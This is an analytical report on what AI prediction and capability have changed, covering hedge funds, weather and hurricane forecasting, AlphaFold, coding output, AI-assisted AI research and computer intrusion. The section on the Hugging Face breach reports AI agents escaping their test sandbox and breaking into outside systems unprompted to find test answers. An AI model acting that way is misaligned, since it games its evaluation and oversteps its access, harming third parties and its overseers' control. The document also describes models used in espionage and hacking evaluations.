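The Medallion fund, which James Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies has run since 1988, has the best long-term record of profit from machine prediction. Its programs search for faint patterns in market prices and make large numbers of trades based on them. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them, with total trading profits of more than $100 billion. Luck can't plausibly explain three decades of such returns.

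The advantage on each trade was tiny. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the firm, as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time. At that rate, the chance of winning more than half of 10,001 independent trades of equal size is 93%, and over millions of such trades it is almost certain.

Medallion shows how much a market can limit a superhuman predictor's profits. At 66% a year for 31 years, $100 million would have grown to more than $600 trillion, more than the wealth of all the world's households. Renaissance has instead kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because large purchases push prices up and use up the advantage. The fund stopped taking new outside investors in 1993, and Renaissance later bought out the remaining ones. Renaissance's funds for outsiders hold investments for longer and have done far worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%,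 while the largest of those funds lost about a fifth of its value.

Most of Medallion's profit came from other traders. Its trading may have made prices slightly more accurate, but rival firms would probably have found many of the same patterns. The clearest effects on the wider world came from how its owners spent the money. Simons gave billions of dollars to science and mathematics. Mercer funded the news site Breitbart and the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, and his family was among the most important backers of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

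So skill at prediction did bring some power, but people held it. The sums were also small compared with government spending, since $100 billion is less than the United States federal government now spends in a week. An AI system that controlled its own winnings could use them for its own aims, but its trading profits would be limited in the same way.

### Whether decisions have improved

Cheap forecasts may matter more than slightly better ones. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a question and take a week to answer it, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. At that price, an organisation could afford forecasts for thousands of decisions that nobody would have paid an expert to study.

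Some organisations already buy AI forecasts, and The Straits Times reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to do so. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop, and it has worked for the British government. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks AI forecasts are probably having a small effect on markets, because some customers trade on them, but he is guessing, and his company sells such forecasts. No published case seems to show a government or company making measurably better decisions because of AI forecasts.

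A more accurate forecast often doesn't change the decision. A company that approves any project with at least a 40% chance of success will make the same choice whether the forecast is 60% or 65%. Telling the Future adds that decision-makers find a single probability hard to use, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. AI systems can answer these questions at length, which may prove more useful than their accuracy.

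People may also ignore forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They estimated the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His movement has put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he didn't give up on it. He argued in Astral Codex Ten that the question was too unlike those the systems had already forecast well. He may be right, but the most important decisions often depend on similarly unusual questions.

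A company that chooses among hundreds of similar projects a year could directly measure the benefit of AI forecasts by giving them to managers for a random half of the projects and comparing the profits from the two halves a few years later. A government could do the same with small grants or inspections, but not with wars, which are too few and too different.

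## Weather, proteins and software

Weather forecasts are easier to judge than forecasts of wars and elections, because weather services issue them every few hours and compare each with the weather that followed. Many of these services now use AI routinely, as do biologists who study proteins and people who write software. In all three fields, we can trace AI's effects from the task itself, through the people who use it, to results that matter to everyone else, such as storm damage, health and useful products.

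### Learned models of the weather

A conventional weather model simulates the atmosphere by dividing it into boxes and using the laws of physics to calculate how the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each box change over the next few minutes. It starts from current conditions and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. A learned model replaces the physics equations with a neural network, which its developers train on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead from its current state. The network then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

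The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics model since February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), both models start from the same estimate of current conditions, which draws on about 60 million observations. AIFS uses roughly a thousandth of the energy the physics model needs to make a forecast.

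AIFS is also more accurate on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors for forecasts several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model's. The physics model's best upgrade in more than a decade improved its scores by several per cent. For rain and snow, AIFS can forecast half a day to a day further ahead with about the same accuracy, so its four-day forecast is about as good as the physics model's forecast for three to three and a half days. Weather services have usually gained about one day of lead time per decade, so AIFS provided five to ten years of ordinary progress at once.

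Both models start from the same measurements, so the improvement must come from a better model of how weather develops. This means the physics model had not reached the limit set by chaos. But the gain is modest, and it doesn't refute Grace's guess that AI won't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

AIFS is worse than the physics model at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones, which it seriously underestimates. Its grid is also coarser, with points 31 kilometres apart compared with 9. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. Much of the training data for learned models also comes from physics models, which scientists use to fill the gaps between past observations.

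AIFS has to be compared with physics models to show what AI adds, because computers have been superhuman at calculating forecasts since the 1950s. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson once calculated a six-hour forecast by hand. It took him about six weeks, and he predicted an enormous change in air pressure on a day when the pressure hardly changed. AIFS is faster than the best physics model and produces better forecasts on most measures.

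### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasting does have a human comparator. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center write the official forecast after comparing and blending many models. In 2025 they began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared its results with the official forecasts:

| Region, 2025 season | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
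|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better up to three days ahead | Official forecast better at 12 hours and at four days, otherwise about equal |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best at every range; specialised hurricane models beat DeepMind beyond two days |

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm paths was larger in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The average official five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres), so a 30% improvement would reduce it by about 90 kilometres. At the rate official Atlantic forecasts have improved over the past 20 years, specialists would have needed six to eight years to achieve the same reduction. The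 30% figure covers only part of one season, and the full-season figure may be smaller.

DeepMind's lead is more striking because the specialists could see its forecasts while writing their own. They would have predicted paths more accurately by copying them. But part of that lead comes from the specialists' choice to adjust their forecasts gradually, because evacuations are expensive and officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that changes direction every six hours. According to Lowry, DeepMind had the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

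They have since relied more heavily on AI. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, they closely matched their forecast to DeepMind's from the beginning, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind had predicted a landfall in that part of the state from the start.

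The specialists took a similar risk with Hurricane Melissa in 2025. KSL reports that when the storm was still in Category 1, they relied largely on DeepMind's projections to predict that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. It reached Category 5 before it struck Jamaica. Two successes are weak evidence of average accuracy, which the seasonal figures measure better, but in both cases experts relied on a system whose reasoning they can't inspect when they issued public warnings.

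The other large weakness of learned models may also be temporary. AIFS predicted hurricane paths well in 2025, but according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), it showed "no skill whatsoever" at predicting their strength. ECMWF's engineers then trained a second AI system to predict and correct AIFS's mistakes. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected forecasts were comparable to those of leading models on 2025 storms left out of the training. Lowry cautions that the correction so far works only for single forecasts, not for the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

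### Storm damage and harvests

Better forecasts reduce losses. The economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik estimated in 2024 that improvements since 2007 had cut the total cost of a major hurricane in the United States by 19%, or about $5 billion on average. People who expected stronger winds spent more on protection and less on rebuilding. But nearly all of those improvements came before AI forecasting, and they were in predicting wind speed, where DeepMind's model is little or no better than the official forecast. Its more accurate predictions of a hurricane's path are probably valuable too, since they help officials decide which towns to evacuate, but nobody appears to have measured how much money or how many lives they have saved.

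A warning also can't prevent all the damage. Jamaicans had days of notice before Melissa, enough time to leave low-lying areas, but they couldn't move their houses or crops.

Indian farmers who sow before the monsoon properly arrives can lose their seed in a dry spell. In a randomised trial across 250 villages, the economist Fiona Burlig and her colleagues tested whether forecasts change farmers' decisions by giving some of them a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well in advance. Farmers whose forecast was for later rain than they had expected planted less land, and those whose forecast was for earlier rain spent more on their crops.

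That forecast didn't come from a modern machine-learning model, but India's government has since sent AI forecasts to far more people. In 2025 about 38 million farmers received predictions of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead, including a correct prediction that its advance would stall. If these farmers responded as the ones in the trial did, the forecasts changed planting on a very large scale. No published trial seems to have measured how an AI forecast affected harvests.

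### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order. It looks up similar proteins in other species and looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together during evolution, which suggests they touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses this information to predict a three-dimensional structure and estimate how reliable each part is.

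In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. The teams included experts who could use any software and their own judgement, so AlphaFold was superhuman in quality compared with experts using ordinary tools.

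AlphaFold is less accurate than a good experiment. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with about a hundred structures from X-ray experiments. The median difference was 1.0 ångströms, whereas two experiments on the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6. About a tenth of the parts that AlphaFold rated as most reliable had errors of more than 2 ångströms, which are too large for detailed work on drugs. AlphaFold also usually gives a single shape for a protein that switches between several.

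AlphaFold's advantage over experiments, then, is speed and volume. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database to more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had published in the previous half century. The gain in knowledge was smaller than that, because many of these proteins are closely related and many of the predictions are unreliable. The gain is easier to judge for human proteins. Experiments had covered 17% of their amino acids, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%.

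None of this would have been possible without the experimenters, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that they had found.

### From structures to research

Biologists adopted AlphaFold very quickly. DeepMind says that more than three million researchers have used it, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. In a typical case, a team studying fertilisation used AlphaFold to search for proteins that might attach to those known on the surface of sperm, and found one called Tmem81. They then showed in the laboratory that male zebrafish and mice without it were infertile. AlphaFold replaced a long search, but the researchers still had to choose the question and do the experiments.

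The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that AlphaFold hasn't made experiments unnecessary. A predicted structure can help scientists interpret X-ray data that they couldn't make sense of before.

The 40% figure probably overstates AlphaFold's effect, because ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first and would have published more anyway. Comparing adopters with similar scientists can reduce this bias but can't remove it, and DeepMind, which publicised the finding, benefits from a large number. But even half that effect would be a big change for a science in which each structure takes so much work, so AlphaFold has still had a large effect on its field.

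### From research to medicine

The Innovation Growth Lab also found that clinical papers were about twice as likely to cite work connected to AlphaFold as other work in structural biology, though these citations don't show that the work has led to treatments.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. A chemist who knows the protein's shape can use docking software to predict which of millions of molecules might fit it. In 2024, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues did this for two proteins in the brain, then made and tested the most promising molecules. About as many worked when they had used AlphaFold's structures as when they had used experimental ones. But in an earlier study, Felix Wong and colleagues used docking with AlphaFold's structures to predict which bacterial proteins various antibiotics attach to, and the predictions were no better than guessing. Experimental structures hardly helped,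 so the weak step was the docking software.

In an early demonstration of AlphaFold's speed, the drug company Insilico Medicine looked for a molecule that would attach to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Nobody had found the protein's shape by experiment. Using AlphaFold's predicted structure and its own AI software, the company found one within 30 days after making only seven compounds. The molecule attached only weakly, so it was a starting point from which chemists might develop a drug over several years.

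The best-known drug from AI so far, Insilico's treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease, rentosertib, came from other AI tools. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is promising, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety.

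Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at how drugs and vaccines discovered with AI had done in human trials by the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 out of 24 (88%) succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs in the past. In the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, four out of ten succeeded, about the same as usual. So AI may have helped chemists design safer molecules without helping biologists choose better targets. But ten drugs are too few to rule out a real improvement in the second phase.

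Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors. In early 2025 he expected its first drugs to enter trials by the end of that year, but he later moved the date to the end of 2026. No regulator appears to have approved a drug that started from an AlphaFold structure. Drug development usually takes more than ten years, over half of it in human trials, so an approval within about five years of AlphaFold's release would have been surprising. For now, AlphaFold's benefits to health are a forecast.

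### Twice as many pull requests

Software should face fewer obstacles, since a company can write a program and deliver it to customers the same day. Programmers submit changes in bundles called pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, a software company with several hundred engineers set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

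The company met its target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average increase at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods are too strict because they attribute most of the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI.

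The developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of bug fixes and new features rose faster than the total number of pull requests. The gain was concentrated in newer projects. In code from before 2022, adopting AI was associated with only 12% more pull requests, and that increase could have been due to chance.

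Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and checked 84% of pull requests by the end. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that rate wouldn't include changes with bugs that nobody had noticed, or code that will be hard to change in five years.

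The decline in human review may be less widespread than this company suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined tens of thousands of pull requests per quarter and found that people reviewed those written with AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

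He and colleagues call the company an unusually favourable case. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and its spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Their study also counts only pull requests, so it doesn't show what the added code was worth.

### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. For developers who adopted all three, the gain shrank at almost every stage:

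| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180% increase in coding activity, measured by commits, led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at consumers' use of new apps in four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

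Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a version of the bottleneck argument in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes. If both count equally, their estimate corresponds to

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code that arrives from the earlier stage and H is the human effort available to deal with it. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If AI supplied an unlimited amount of code, output would rise only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but any weights give a ceiling as long as people remain necessary at the later stage.

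The limit would rise if AI also took over the later stage. He and colleagues saw this begin when AI reviewers replaced human ones, so the estimates from 2022 to 2026 may not hold for the next generation of tools. But better agents can't make consumers spend more hours a day using apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps failed because they were bad or because people hadn't found them yet.

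Their marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where much of the benefit might be. The company that He and colleagues studied sells to businesses, and its customers may well have gained from the extra features, but neither study would detect that.

These studies support a claim of superhuman speed and volume, since no programmer can write 17 times as much code as an equally skilled colleague. They don't directly test whether the code is better than an expert's, and they provide no evidence that it is. AI's success at finding security flaws does suggest that it may be better than most experts at some parts of the job. Extra code has to wait for review before it is useful, whereas a forecaster can use a more accurate weather forecast immediately.

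### AI research at an AI company

AI companies write a lot of software, so if AI made them faster at improving AI, the bottlenecks elsewhere might matter less. The most detailed public figures are Anthropic's own. Outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic sells the model whose abilities they describe.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged. He and colleagues' results make this less impressive, since AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at their company by April 2026 but output roughly doubled at best. Human review also became the slowest step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company itself cited Amdahl's law.

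Research also involves choosing questions and interpreting results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its findings. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later. This is progress, but human researchers had already chosen the questions and found the answers.

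In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. They might give Claude too much credit, and the boundary between leading a project and doing most of the work on it is a matter of judgement. The rise is better evidence than the level, as long as the raters used the same standard throughout.

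Even if the 26% is accurate, progress may not be much faster. If this work used to take up 26% of the time, Claude now does it instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, which fits this estimate. But AI could be making Anthropic's research 50% faster, which would be very important over several years, without doubling its speed.

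### Whether the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to model the feedback between AI and AI research. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.8%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so each improvement in AI leads to another that is 40% as large.

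In a simple version with one loop and a product of r, an initial improvement of 1% eventually becomes

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) per cent.

When r is 0.4, the total is about 1.7%. If r is 1 or more, the improvements never shrink and the process continues until something else stops it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but appear to be getting stronger.

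This is reassuring about the present but much less so about the near future. The total rises steeply before r reaches 1, and is already 10% when r is 0.9, so AI could greatly speed up its own development without ever sustaining the process alone. The estimate is uncertain because the elasticities depend on how much AI helps researchers, and the companies own the best data on that.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad improvement. An AI company can measure progress on coding and research tests every day, so its systems may get better at those tests much faster than at other valuable work. The share of research that Claude leads could then keep rising while drug trials take as long as before and it is still hard to find users for new apps.

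## Computer intrusion and the discovery of software flaws

A break-in needs nobody's approval, unlike extra code, which has little effect until colleagues review it and customers use it. A person or AI system that controls a machine can immediately copy its files, move its owner's money or shut it down. In 2026 AI agents broke into several real organisations, in at least one case without anyone telling them to, and security companies reported a surge of attacks in the autumn. It is less clear how much of this depended on skill that human experts lack.

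### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an imitation of a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

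A month later a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had never completed.

This performance isn't superhuman compared with experts. The 20-hour estimate implies that professionals could do the job, whereas the April version failed seven times out of ten. When it succeeded, it may well have been faster and cheaper than a professional, but AISI didn't test it against people.

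The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because no staff were watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that its performance against strong defences is still unknown. However, the test may understate the model's ability, because AISI limited the computing power for each attempt and results were still improving at the limit.

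### Flaws that experts had missed

The case that AI is superhuman is stronger for finding exploitable software flaws. Kearns (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, describes two that Mythos Preview found within weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The other had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and five million automated tests had failed to detect it. A third flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let criminals run a fake bank website that looked genuine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

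A flaw's age shows that experts missed it, but they may never have looked closely. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and some of it may have gone years without an expert reading it line by line.

Firefox is a better test because its developer, Mozilla, has its own security staff and has paid outsiders to report flaws for more than 20 years. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two browser versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

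Anthropic sells the model, but outsiders have checked many of its findings. By November, external security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws in open-source software and confirmed 94% of them. Others would have found some of these flaws anyway. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that maintainers had fixed several flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that a competitor, AISLE, had found and repaired one in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic did.

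The effect has been large across the industry. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that companies and researchers added 17,004 flaws to a public catalogue in October 2026, up from 4,235 in October 2025. The number rated high or critical rose almost fivefold, from 1,718 to 8,491. Some of the growth could come from trivial or unreliable reports, but the number of flaws that Microsoft fixes has also risen. Kovacs's *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,413 in October, up from about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft gives AI much of the credit, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

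### Skill, cost and number of copies

An attacker with many copies doesn't need to be very skilled. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, as in AISI's April test, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. That assumes failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt there is a probability d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

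p / (p + (1 − p)d),

which is only 46% if d is 0.5, however many copies the attacker has.

Copies of an AI help more when they attack different victims, because an alarm at one company may not protect the others. In October, Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reported that hackers used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 companies. That success rate of about 8% would be poor for an expert who spent a week on each target, but some of the break-ins cost only about $50.

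Security companies describe a similar change. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security firm, said a team of a few people can now attack hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. CrowdStrike, another security firm, said less-skilled hackers are carrying out attacks that once required the resources of a government. AI is bringing many more people close to expert level, and this can do a lot of damage even if no system surpasses the best experts. Many attacks still succeed because of basic security gaps, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*.

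### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an unreleased model was mainly responsible and the models were running with reduced safeguards. About 700 of some 1,200 AI agents took part, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

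According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things".

This break-in is the most direct evidence so far that AI ability can have effects outside a test without a person directing it. The agents gained access to another company's computers and used it for an aim of their own. That aim was narrow and gave them little use for most of what they could reach, which probably limited the harm more than any defence did. The harm could have been much worse if the agents had been trying to steal money or secrets.

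The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their tests, and that the models had also got into other outside organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they can't give a complete history of these events.

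Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems. The earliest of these tests took place in April, about three months before the public heard of them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

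In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

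Claude's errors limited this campaign. It sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check what it told them. Their dependence on Anthropic's service also limited them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed their accounts and warned the victims. Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to check its estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

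Hackers can avoid the second limit by running a model on their own computers. They can't avoid the first, but it matters less as models become more reliable.

### The attacks of October 2026

The best evidence of wider damage comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies, published in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most reported far more break-ins in October 2026 than before:

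| Company | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, but no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change from a year earlier |

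The rise is probably real, because so many companies in different countries saw it. Its size is less certain. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Those victims presumably called other firms, so the same break-in may appear in several companies' figures for requests. Security companies also benefit when people worry about attacks. They blame AI, but nobody has compared these attacks with what the same criminals would have done without it.

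Two other counts give different results on whether attackers are using more flaws. Google found that attackers used more than 20 flaws in August 2026 before a fix was available, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used had grown by only 217 in 2026 by 10 November, as Krebs on Security reports. The security firm Cyble counted 245 additions in the whole of 2025, so the list is growing at about the same rate as before. The public catalogue gained about 95,000 flaws over the same part of 2026, so either attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI is helping to find, or nobody has caught them doing so.

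Several governments were among the victims. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and Canada's government blamed AI for attacks on its own systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). No personal data appears to have leaked in the British attack (TechRadar, *'We are too busy currently'*). CrowdStrike says that hackers allegedly working for Chinese intelligence have used an AI tool to break into several government agencies and companies since mid-October.

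Criminals also face bottlenecks, and one gang had started breaking into companies faster than it could collect ransoms. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when an American company agreed to pay, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

### The Binance theft

The largest known loss came on 29 October, when thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korea, but the sister of the country's leader called the accusation a provocation. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), so the thieves may still have about $3.5 billion. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* notes that American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for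 North Korea's weapons.

Binance's account doesn't show that superhuman skill made this theft possible. If it had, the theft would be the clearest case yet of AI shifting power from one group to another. The campaign took months and relied on deceiving employees, and the thieves misused an AI tool that belonged to Binance. They benefited from the tool's access inside the company, which a fairly ordinary program might also have had. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, before any model could finish AISI's simulated attack.

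### Repairs fall behind

Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that in November a researcher used Claude to find a flaw in Microsoft Outlook that attackers were already using, and that Microsoft released a fix. But people still do much of the checking and repairing, and they have fallen far behind.

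Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its models find. Openwall (2026) recorded the totals for May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers don't always announce them. Anthropic's models have also found more than 30,000 possible flaws that no external firm has reviewed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

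In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The criticism about fixes is still fair, since only 12% of the reported flaws are known to be fixed. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of the rest, because attackers could use them, and it publishes a coded record of each finding so that outsiders can later check the record against the details.

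Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Slow repairs are therefore partly due to a shortage of volunteers, which money could reduce.

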